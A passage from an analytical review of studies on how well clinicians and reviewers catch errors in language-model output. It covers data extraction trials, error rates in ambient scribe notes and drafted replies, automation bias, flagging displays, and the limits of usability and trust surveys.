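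Accuracy was 86.7% with access to the summary and 88.1% without (p = 0.42). The slight gain suggested in the abstract, 88.0% against 86.4%, comes from comparing answers for which physicians chose to use the summary with answers for which they used the record. They may have chosen the summary for easier questions. They used it for over 80% of questions about heart procedures but only 28% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs. The same problem affects the finding that physicians who used the summary more finished faster.

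*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used research articles instead of patient records. Five reviewers filled in forms about articles on mpox. The 20 completed forms took an average of 27.5 minutes each with a summary by OpenAI's o3, an older model, and 34.5 minutes without one. After adjustment for reviewer and article, the saving was 7.9 minutes (95% confidence interval, 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved; P = .099), so the result is compatible with no saving or with a very useful one.

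Accuracy was 100% in both groups, as judged by the first author, who did not know which reviewers had used the model. This is limited evidence of safety because only nine forms involved the model. Even with an error rate of one form in four, all nine would be correct about 8% of the time.

| Study | Minutes without help | Minutes with help | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
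| Neuse and colleagues | 9.4 | 3.6 | 68.6% | 89.4% |
| Gao and colleagues | 9.67 | 6.03 | not worse with help | not worse with help |
| Verma and colleagues | 10.30 | 9.45 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Ishikane and colleagues | 34.5 | 27.5 | 100% | 100% |

The tools replaced different amounts of work. At Mount Sinai, reviewers received a filled-in form and only had to check it. The heart-failure physicians read a separate summary and then answered the questions themselves. To verify a statement, they had to scroll to a list of references at the bottom, and some asked for sources that appear when the cursor hovers over the text. In the mpox trial, the model only summarized each article, and reviewers still had to assess the article and propose a clinical action themselves. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each article, probably less than half of the average text.

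There was also less room for improvement in the other two trials, where the heart-failure physicians were already 88% accurate and the mpox reviewers 100%. Chart reviewers at Mount Sinai got almost a third of the values wrong, which Neuse and colleagues attribute mostly to the search burden.

The time saved also depends on how carefully people check the output. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft Copilot to extract pain and improvement scores for 26 patients, with a supporting snippet for each. Time per patient fell from about 30 minutes to two or three, including only a few seconds of verification. The output matched the human reviewers' scores for 92% of pain ratings and 94% of improvement ratings. The researchers scored it before any correction, so the results don't show whether a few seconds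 were enough to find the mismatches.

Checking can also feel less satisfying than searching. Participants in the Scout trial reported less mental demand and effort with the tool but rated their own performance slightly lower. Blinded evaluators did not find their work worse. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they found themselves.

### Different errors from models and people

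If a model and a human reviewer make different mistakes, the reviewer could concentrate on the fields where the model is weak. Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026), in *Who Fails Where?*, looked for such fields in 49 ultrasound reports from patients examined for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside the womb. They compared a clinical research assistant with three models that run on a personal computer, each filling in 185 fields per report.

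The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, got 86.0% of the fields right, while the research assistant got 98.4% right. That is about 26 wrong fields per report for the model and three for the assistant.

The assistant rarely misunderstood the medical content. Typical mistakes involved the data-entry rules, such as reading a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not splitting them across the three fields. The model did well on dates and numbers but worse when it had to interpret a negation or match a clinical term to one of the permitted categories.

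| Field type | Number of fields | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2 | 97.3% |
| Numeric | 6 | 92.7% |
| Text | 19 | 80.0% |
| Categorical | 157 | 77.3% |

The table accounts for 184 fields, not 185, and the average accuracy weighted by number of fields is 78.3%, well below the published 86.0%. The pattern across field types may still be right, but the absolute error rates are uncertain.

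They also do not apply to language models in general. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, a model scored at least 99.5% on 40 synthetic cancer letters with 14 fields each, compared with 98.0% for a human annotator. That task was easier because the letters were synthetic rather than real reports and 14 fields are easier to define than 185.

Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that labelled the seven most clinically important fields as critical. Mean accuracy rose from 87.0% to 88.8%, a small change given that the standard deviation between reports was more than six points. They conclude that the errors reflect the model's limits and that refining prompts will not fix them. The errors may reflect the model's limits, but the experiment doesn't show that refining prompts can't help, because it only emphasized certain fields without explaining how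 to fill them in. Hein and colleagues reduced errors by rewriting definitions, which this prompt did not do.

### Sending only some fields to a reviewer

Li and colleagues propose that software check dates and numbers by rule and pass only the exceptions to a person. People would check every text and categorical field, using a link from each value to its source. The idea is sensible, but it would save reviewers very little work in their own schema, because 176 of the 184 fields in the table are text or categorical.

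This worked example illustrates the trade-off, using the accuracies by field type. It assumes that a reviewer needs ten seconds per field, close to the medians of eight and 13 seconds for the two fields with the most reliable savings at Mount Sinai. It also assumes that the reviewer catches nine out of ten errors in the fields they check, and that the rules catch none. In the last row, the reviewer skips every field the model marked "not mentioned". For that row, 110 of the text and categorical fields are marked that way, and 20 of those should have a value.

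| Fields the reviewer checks | Number | Minutes per report | Errors left per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 39.9 |
| All | 184 | 30.7 | 4.0 |
| Text and categorical | 176 | 29.3 | 4.4 |
| Text and categorical with a proposed value | 66 | 11.0 | 22.4 |

The proposal saves 80 seconds per report but leaves an average of about half an error more in each. If rules caught most errors in dates and numbers, this trade-off would be reasonable, though the benefit would be small. Rules can flag a nodule with only two dimensions, but they can't detect that a correctly formatted date belongs to a different scan.

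Skipping the empty fields saves almost 20 minutes but misses all 20 omissions. The estimate for full review is optimistic, since people are unlikely to catch nine out of ten omissions at ten seconds per field.

Even after full review, more errors remain here than the three the research assistant made. To match the assistant working from scratch, a reviewer would have to catch about 93% of the model's errors, or 89% if the overall accuracy of 86.0% is correct. A project might get better data without this model's draft.

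Selective review works better when the reliable fields make up a larger share of the form. In a form with 100 dates and numbers and 20 categorical fields, the same rule would remove five-sixths of the work. The team should also consider how much harm an error would do. Dates had the fewest errors, but a wrong date of diagnosis distorts a survival analysis, so a researcher may want to check every diagnosis date.

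Reviewers can also use the software's confidence to choose which values to check. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes this method for clinical trial protocols. A second language model judged the extracted items, and experts reviewed those with low confidence plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because reviewing only low-confidence items would miss confident mistakes. In the ultrasound example, a reviewer who checked 100 random dates and numbers would expect to find about six errors, enough to show that these fields are less reliable than they look.

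Checking only selected fields also misses reports on which the model fails as a whole. Accuracy fell below 65% on some ultrasound reports, leaving more than 60 fields wrong in each. These reports had unusual layouts or many negated and conditional findings. A reviewer who is used to occasional errors may not notice that a report has far more of them, so Li and colleagues suggest sending such reports to full review.

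### Experiments that change the display

Studies of how tools display their output often measure trust or speed instead of how many errors reviewers catch. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust significantly further. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with valid ones, so at least some noticed a bad source. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines on spinal scans, with or without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. An uncertainty display should make people slow down where the model is unsure, but average review time can't show whether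 they did.

Highlights can make reading much faster. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports a pilot in which three experts decided whether research articles met the criteria for a review. With relevant passages highlighted and explained, the time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one. Reviewers and system agreed on 91% of decisions, but the reviewers didn't have time to read whole articles, so they were very unlikely to notice an important passage that wasn't highlighted.

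A tool can also show the reviewer only the extracted passage. In *Large Language Model–Supported Identification of Intellectual Disabilities in Clinical Free-Text Summaries*, people classified patients from passages that a model had picked out. With one model, the passages averaged three tokens, compared with 190 for the whole note, and F1 was 0.867, compared with 0.863 for full automation. With a second model, whose own classifications were poor, human judgment raised F1 by 0.436. People can therefore correct wrong conclusions drawn from good passages, but they add little when the model already classifies about as well as its passages allow.

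Showing the model's answer first can also influence the reviewer's judgment. *The LLM Effect* (2024) compared topic labels that experts assigned with and without a model's suggestions. The model's labels had a precision of only 44.0% against those the experts had assigned unaided. When experts saw the suggestions, they largely agreed with them and worked much faster. A review screen could instead show the passage first and reveal the proposed value after the reviewer has chosen one, though this would lose some of the time saved.

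Links can also run from the source to the output. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested links between phrases in a summary and passages in its source, and readers used them in both directions. Starting from the source would be particularly useful for patient notes because a sentence about a bleed that has no link to any field would stand out as a possible omission.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a display that points out likely omissions. A language model scores each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. The software flags important, poorly covered source sentences in blue and unsupported summary sentences in red. The researchers set the thresholds on labeled examples so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions go unflagged.

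Three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with flags, and highlighted important content that the summary lacked.

| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Highlighted by the clinician or flagged by the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise to 79.0% includes every correct flag, even those the clinician ignored. Clinicians highlighted only about half of the sentences flagged as omissions. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by ten points, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). An automated check of the edited summaries found similar reductions in omissions with and without flags. The red flags did not clearly help either, since clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates.

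The software also has to flag many source sentences to meet its guarantee. It flagged 29% as possible omissions for transcripts of visits and 62% for summaries of hospital stays, which leaves the reviewer rereading most of the record in the second case.

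## How often clinicians miss errors in generated text

A reviewer of an extracted table compares each value with one passage, whereas a clinician who signs a drafted note, discharge summary or reply to a patient must check a page of prose, usually without a list of fields or a link from each claim to its source. The number of errors that remain depends on how many the draft contained and what share the clinician catches, but most studies have measured only one of these.

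### How many drafts contain errors

The most detailed counts come from ambient scribes, which draft a note from the recording of a visit. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations came from two public research collections and 40 scenarios the team wrote, so the study involved no real patients. Language models checked each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. A filter for importance left 5,898, and the team instructed two models from different companies to refute each one if they reasonably could. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

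Many of these errors could affect treatment. The largest group concerned allergies and medication, with 111 findings that amount to about 47 distinct errors, because several searches could find the same mistake. One note recorded half the prescribed dose of paracetamol, and another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes wrote physical examinations into the notes of telephone consultations. Others recorded plans as already carried out, such as an ECG "performed" in clinic that the patient still had to book.

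The scribes also tended to fill gaps. When a patient's name was inaudible, one called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a hospital, the patient record would normally supply names and dates. Without errors in names and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

These percentages depend heavily on how strictly errors are counted. On a sample of the proposed errors, the same model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12, but the two also accepted as errors all 13 rejected candidates mixed in with them, so these checks don't show which standard is right. Either the strict standard rejects many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them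 a possible error.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health assessed 356 of their own scribe drafts over two months in 2024. They reported accidental omissions in 18%, close to the 15.4% that Fox and colleagues found with a very different method. According to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), 19 notes (5.3%) contained an error that the physician rated as a serious or imminent risk if left in place. These figures are minimums, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed.

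A randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025) covered far more visits, including 48,349 in which physicians used one of two scribes. But as Fox and colleagues point out, it measured physicians' experience and used a survey rather than an audit of the notes to assess errors, so it provides no comparable error rate.

Error rates per sentence look much lower than rates per note for the same software. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors review 12,999 sentences from generated notes, and the doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If hallucinations occur independently across sentences, a 20-sentence note has a 26% chance (1 − 0.9853²⁰) of containing at least one.

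These findings do not show that AI scribes make more mistakes than clinicians. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison. One scribe vendor compared the two and reported hallucinations in 31% of its own notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. Grattan and colleagues found errors in copied passages in 86% of the intensive care notes they studied, which were written without a language model.

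### Tests in which the errors were known

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four. In a survey, 90% of participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

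*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that counted errors in drafts clinicians used for real patients in a pediatric emergency department. The researchers randomized 153 children to ordinary discharge documents or to documents drafted by a language model on the hospital's own computers. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with drafts. Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but caught only six of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

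An unsupported addition often mentions something the clinician does not remember. A wrong expansion replaces a familiar abbreviation with a medical phrase that may well fit the sentence. With 22 errors of each kind, both rates are uncertain (roughly 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations), but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but counting edits can overstate how carefully they reviewed, because a doctor can reword several sentences for style and still miss a wrong drug in the next. The same caution applies to *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey in which 41% of the British general practitioners who used scribes reported correcting nearly all their notes.

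*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarizes the study with the lowest detection rate. Junior clinicians in simulated encounters read medical information from GPT-4o, a model that is now outdated, and detected 15.8% of its hallucinations. Thirteen percent of the participants detected none, and participants did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

| What clinicians reviewed | Reviewers | Known errors | Share caught |
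|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | Errors in 4 of 18 drafts | about 33% |
| Emergency discharge documents | Clinicians on duty | 22 unsupported additions | 82% |
| Emergency discharge documents | Clinicians on duty | 22 wrong abbreviation expansions | 27% |
| Medical information in simulated cases | Junior clinicians | Hallucinations by GPT-4o | 15.8% |

The rates are hard to compare because the tasks differ. A clinician reading a discharge draft has just treated the child and has the record open, while the junior clinicians had to know or look up whether a medical statement was true. Neither PcMED Project nor Ashoo mentions a time limit, so their participants may have had longer than they would between appointments, whereas the emergency clinicians worked under ordinary conditions.

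### Advice that misleads a trained reader

Two further experiments measured how wrong suggestions change decisions. They compared results on the same task with good and bad suggestions, which makes the machine's effect easier to isolate, but neither involved drafted documents.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice. About 70% of each group consulted it. Ashoo reports that the group given faulty advice scored 76%, and the group given correct advice scored 90%. If the whole gap came from the 70% who consulted ChatGPT, the faulty advice lowered their scores by about 20 points.

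Ashoo adds that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial cannot show this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison. It does show that a 20-hour course does not eliminate the bias, though the course may have reduced it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the other experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy among the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

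### When review made the documents better

The strongest evidence in favor of human review comes from a trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) asked 17 physicians in the eye department to produce a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patient records. Eight physicians edited drafts from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that was modest even by the standards of early 2025, when the trial ran. The other nine wrote the documents themselves from the same templates. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts. Eye specialists then rated every document from 0 to 10 without knowing its source.

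| Mean quality (0 to 10) | Unedited draft | Written from scratch | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

Editing improved the drafts by 1.8 points for summaries and 2.7 for referrals. The edited drafts also scored higher than documents written from scratch, but in the main analysis, which accounts for each physician having written several documents, this difference was significant for referrals (P = .004) and not for summaries (P = .12).

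Editing a summary took 59 seconds less than writing one, which took about seven minutes. Editing a referral took 53 seconds more than writing one, which took under three minutes. Neither difference was significant. Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals vary more from one doctor to the next, so physicians had to rework the fixed template. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes from an analysis of 146,000 patient-portal conversations that editing a drafted reply may also take longer than writing one.

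Some features of the Kyoto trial probably favored the edited drafts. A single specialist rated all the documents for each case, and the department had helped develop the software. The specialists correctly identified 60% of the edited summaries and 76% of the manual ones. With three possible sources, chance would give about a third, so the blinding was only partial. The physicians had short, complete records and no patients waiting.

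More importantly, nobody planted errors or counted how many remained after the physicians' edits. The overall score combines style, completeness and accuracy, so a physician who fixes ten clumsy phrases but misses one wrong dose will raise the score and may still harm the patient. The Kyoto result is therefore compatible with the poor detection rates in the other studies.

In a Korean study of emergency discharge notes, edited drafts also scored higher than notes written manually. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six physicians wrote 300 notes manually and produced another 300 by editing a model's drafts, all from the same 50 cases. On a five-point scale, the edited notes scored 4.38 against 4.20 for correctness, 4.23 against 4.03 for completeness and 4.17 against 3.85 for clinical usefulness. But the drafts had been more complete before the physicians edited them (4.34).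 The physicians evidently deleted some information the raters wanted, so review can introduce omissions as well as remove errors.

The largest improvement on record is for speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of voice software, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about one in eight. The figure may not carry over to AI scribes, because a language model's errors usually make sense in context and so are harder to notice than the out-of-place words that speech recognition often produces.

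In the pediatric trial, the researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but with only 58 drafted cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%.

### Which explanations researchers have tested

The usual explanation for missed errors is that fluency makes the text sound more reliable than it is. The contrast between removed additions and overlooked abbreviations fits this explanation, but those errors differed in other ways too. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the explanation plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. A proper test would present the same errors in both polished and clumsy prose.

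Another explanation is that people stop looking for errors that rarely appear. Fox and colleagues cite a workshop held by the British medicines regulator, where participants warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. Errors were common in the experiments, appearing in 22% of the drafted replies and 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. Neither experiment compared a high error rate with a low one. If rare errors do lower vigilance, clinicians who use an accurate scribe every day may miss a larger share of its errors than these results suggest.

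*For the record* suggests that omissions are particularly hard to identify, but the physicians in Biro's study caught them about as often as outright errors, according to Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. That comparison is weak because it rests on only four faulty drafts. It also concerns short replies, where the patient's question reminds the doctor what the answer should cover. A long hospital record has no such prompt, and the clinicians who tested the display by Bedi and colleagues found only half of the omissions without help.

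Time pressure is an obvious possible cause of missed errors, but none of these studies varied the time allowed. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, a doctor with 20 visits a day would need 90 minutes. A doctor with only 30 minutes must either skim the notes or leave some unread, and a study could easily test how each affects error detection.

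Access to the conversation also affects whether clinicians catch errors. The doctor who signs a scribe's note was in the room, but a colleague who reads it a year later has no way to tell that a sentence is wrong. Even the doctor cannot catch every error from memory. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, an interpreter made 20 errors in simulated visits, and two AI scribes repeated 11 and 12 of them in their notes. Of the ten errors in translating the patient's words, the scribes repeated eight and ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language heard only the interpreter's version, so the wrong note matches what the doctor remembers. These studies did not measure how much a recording helps reviewers, which researchers could do by giving it to half of them.

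*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. This is a correlation, but it supports placing the source next to the claim, which makes checking easier.

### How many errors are left after review

A simple formula connects the two measurements:

errors left = errors in the drafts × share missed

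In *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* (2024), Mass General Brigham reported that 7% of AI-drafted replies to patients would be unsafe without editing. If doctors missed two-thirds of those, as they did in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, about 4.7% of all replies would be unsafe when sent. The two studies used different messages and the 2024 drafts are out of date, so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of current risk.

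The formula also shows why a better model can help less than expected. In the example below, which uses invented error rates, the share of errors missed rises from 40% to 67% where reviewers have become less careful.

| | Errors per 100 drafts | Share missed | Errors left per 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 40% | 12.0 |
| Much better model, same care | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Much better model, less care | 10 | 67% | 6.7 |
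| Slightly better model, less care | 20 | 67% | 13.4 |

With the much better model, errors fall by two-thirds in the drafts but by less than half in the signed notes. With the slightly better model, errors fall by a third in the drafts but rise in the signed notes.

Lower vigilance can cancel out a small improvement in the model but not a large one. Reviewers left 12 errors per 100 of the old model's drafts, so a new model that makes fewer than 12 per 100 will leave fewer errors even if clinicians sign every draft without reading it. How much vigilance falls as drafts improve is unknown, and measuring it would require a trial that varies the error rate.

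The number of errors left after clinicians review a draft depends on the kind of error as well as the total. In the pediatric trial, clinicians left four unsupported additions and 16 misread abbreviations in the documents. If a new model made half as many additions but misread abbreviations as often, the errors in the drafts would drop by a quarter, from 44 to 33. If clinicians caught the same share of each kind as before, the errors left would drop only from 20 to 18. Developers would do more good by working on the errors that people overlook. For example, the software could leave abbreviations as the clinician wrote them.

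### Measures against over-reliance

Warnings are the easiest measure to add, but they appear to do little. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues, a standard notice that the software can make mistakes did not meaningfully change how medical students used feedback they believed came from ChatGPT. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites the trial and reports its researchers' explanation that the students already gave the feedback so little weight that a warning could hardly lower it. Warnings may therefore affect people who trust the software differently. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing the reasons for an output does not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

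When Bedi and colleagues flagged passages for clinicians, the flags did not significantly improve the clinicians' own detection of omissions. In notes drafted from visit transcripts, the software flagged an average of 3.7 sentences per note as unsupported and caught 87.5% of the sentences that were. But only 4.4% of all sentences, or about 1.2 per note, were unsupported, so roughly seven in ten flags were false alarms. Clinicians who learn this from experience may start to ignore the flags.

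A short ranked list of likely errors limits how much a clinician has to read. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that lists the ten most likely omissions from a generated summary of a hospital stay. Two clinicians reviewed the lists for 25 summaries. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.6 of the ten omissions and both confirmed 2.8, so they disagreed about whether the other 2.8 mattered. For a pipeline built on a general language model, at least one confirmed 3.3 and both confirmed 0.7. The test measured the quality of the lists, so it is still unknown whether a busy clinician would read ten candidates and correct the summary.

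A hospital could also have a second language model check each note before a clinician sees it. Fox and colleagues tested such checkers on pairs of notes, one complete and one with a single known error. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing which note has the error. The checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

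The better of two versions of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. If 18 notes in 100 have an omission, as at UC Davis, it would flag about seven of them, miss the other 11, and wrongly flag about five complete notes. The threshold also did not carry over to real scribe notes, so each hospital would have to set its own. A clinician who assumes that unflagged notes are complete could be worse off than without the checker.

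Fox and colleagues also suggest that clinicians closely check allergies and medication, examinations that could not have taken place, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans recorded as done. This takes a minute or so. The advice is based on where the errors occurred, but they did not test whether clinicians who follow it catch more of them.

The experiments above did not test two other measures that look promising. One is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the draft. Writing the whole document first would cancel any time saved, but a doctor could enter only the new prescriptions, any allergies and the working diagnosis at the end of the visit, and the software would highlight differences from the draft. If this took 30 seconds per visit, it would add ten minutes to a day with 20 visits. Because the doctor would make these entries before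 seeing the draft, they would also give the software an independent source to check it against.

The other measure is to plant errors in some drafts and record whether the clinician corrects them. This would measure the detection rate during real work and might also keep clinicians alert. The software would have to restore the correct text before an overlooked error reached the record, and a failure in that step would harm patients. The method is also slow. With one planted error in every 50 drafts, a doctor who signs 20 notes a day would see 20 planted errors in 50 working days. If the doctor caught 12 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%, so a department would have to pool results from several doctors to get a useful estimate.

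## What usability scores and stated trust show about safety

User studies of clinical language tools more often report what people thought of the tool than how many errors clinicians caught. A questionnaire takes a few minutes at the end of a session, while counting caught errors requires planted errors, many drafts and many clinicians. Many studies use the System Usability Scale (SUS), on which about 68 out of 100 is average.

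### Usability scores side by side

| Tool | Year | Participants | SUS | Did the study count the tool errors that users caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPReViz, for building classifiers | 2017 | 5 | 70.5 | No |
| NLP-PIER, full-text search | 2017 | 11 | 69.4 | No |
| NLP-PIER, concept search | 2017 | 11 | 66.1 | No |
| Incidental-findings tool | 2019 | 15 | 78.67 | No, but it compared users' labels with a reference standard |
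| COVID-IQS, for searching research papers | 2020–21 | 12 | 69.4 | No |
| iTEST, for checking trial eligibility | 2025 | 12 | 71.3 (median) | No, but it scored users' final answers |

The two studies that scored users' work came closest to measuring safety, but a correct final answer can mean either that the user caught the tool's mistake or that the tool didn't make one.

NLPReViz's usability score of 70.5 comes from the five people in the early think-aloud sessions, whose answers Trivedi and colleagues published, not from the nine physicians in the 2018 evaluation. Each person's score is a multiple of 2.5, so nine people could not have averaged 70.5. The closest averages they could have produced are 70.3 and 70.6.

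One of the ten SUS items measures how confident users felt using the system, so a tool can score higher if they don't notice its mistakes. In the incidental-findings study, Trivedi and colleagues report an average of 7.67 out of 10 points on this item, although the final models still missed about half of the relevant sentences.

### What a small sample can show

The margin of error around an average score depends on how many people took part and how much they disagreed:

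95% interval = mean ± t × SD / √n

Here n is the number of participants, SD is the standard deviation of their scores, and t is a multiplier of about 2.1 to 2.2 for groups of 11 to 15. The incidental-findings tool had an SD of 9.44, which gives an interval of about 73 to 84, so the tool very probably scores above average with physicians like these.

NLP-PIER's concept search had an SD of 32.4, which gives an interval from about 44 to 88, so the true average could be poor or excellent. Full-text search had an SD of 19.8 and an interval from about 56 to 83. The 3.3-point gap between the two interfaces is therefore very weak evidence of which is easier to use. Narrowing the interval for concept search to five points either side would take about 160 people if their scores varied as much as those of the first 11. It would be more useful to find out why some of the 11 disliked it so much.

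Satisfaction percentages are just as uncertain. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, nine of 14 respondents (64%, 95% interval 39% to 84%) were satisfied with a scribe.

Verbal labels can make a score sound more definite than it is. Bangor and colleagues matched SUS scores to adjectives, and *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* gives their averages as 71.4 for "good" and 85.5 for "excellent". *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses the same researchers' scale for a tool that turns clinicians' questions into database queries, and labels its score of 85.9 "best imaginable", although "excellent" is the closer match by those averages. *Helping patient educators meet health literacy needs* rates a score of 70 as only "passable".

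### Easy to use and often wrong

In a 2026 study, Bodanki and colleagues measured both the ease of use and the accuracy of Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarizes patient records, across a system of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), 97.8% of the clinicians surveyed found it easy to use. The researchers also split 671 of its summaries into 40,452 separate facts and checked each one with software, which flagged 11.79% as hallucinated, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average summary.

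The exact rate is uncertain. In a validation on five summaries, the checker disagreed with physicians on about nine of 295 facts. The true rate would be nearer 9% if all such disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all were missed hallucinations. The rate depends even more on how a hallucination is defined. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Chiranthan, 2026) found an average hallucination rate of 35% in generated visit notes when every statement had to appear in the transcript, but 9% when the scoring accepted legitimate medical rewording and inference. An automated check is therefore not enough to support Yesil Science's description of the flagged facts as fabricated.

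The tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Because so much of the text is copied, a few recent notes may contain most of what matters, so this figure doesn't measure how much the summaries omitted. But a fact found only in an older note could easily be missing. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a doctor who reads one version can't know what another would have included.

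The survey respondents did not treat ease of use as a reason for trust. Only 45.9% were comfortable relying on the output with little checking, and 45.3% expected the tool to make them more efficient. The first question's result alone would suggest a much more favorable view of the tool than its users held.

Research on ambient scribes has the same imbalance on a larger scale. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026. Clinician satisfaction was consistently high, but formal accuracy audits were rare, and only four studies were randomized trials. The audits found substantial error rates, with omissions a recurring problem. Real-world studies almost never graded errors by the harm they could do. Few studies reported room noise or microphone placement, although both affect the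 audio the software receives.

Clinicians can benefit from AI scribes even when the notes contain errors. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports that both scribes in the trial by Lukac and colleagues brought some improvement in measures of burnout but continued to produce clinically significant inaccuracies. Notes can also read well without being safe for patients. *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scribe output tested was fluent and clear but weaker on factual accuracy and on capturing new medications.

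### Why clinicians' error reports are not an audit

Some studies ask clinicians about errors as well as satisfaction. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they occurred frequently. Examples included drug allergies, weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, 64% had come across a clinically relevant error in generated documents.

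These figures are percentages of people, not notes, and they depend on how carefully people check. If 20% of staff report errors in one department and 60% do in another, the first department may have a better scribe or less attentive readers.

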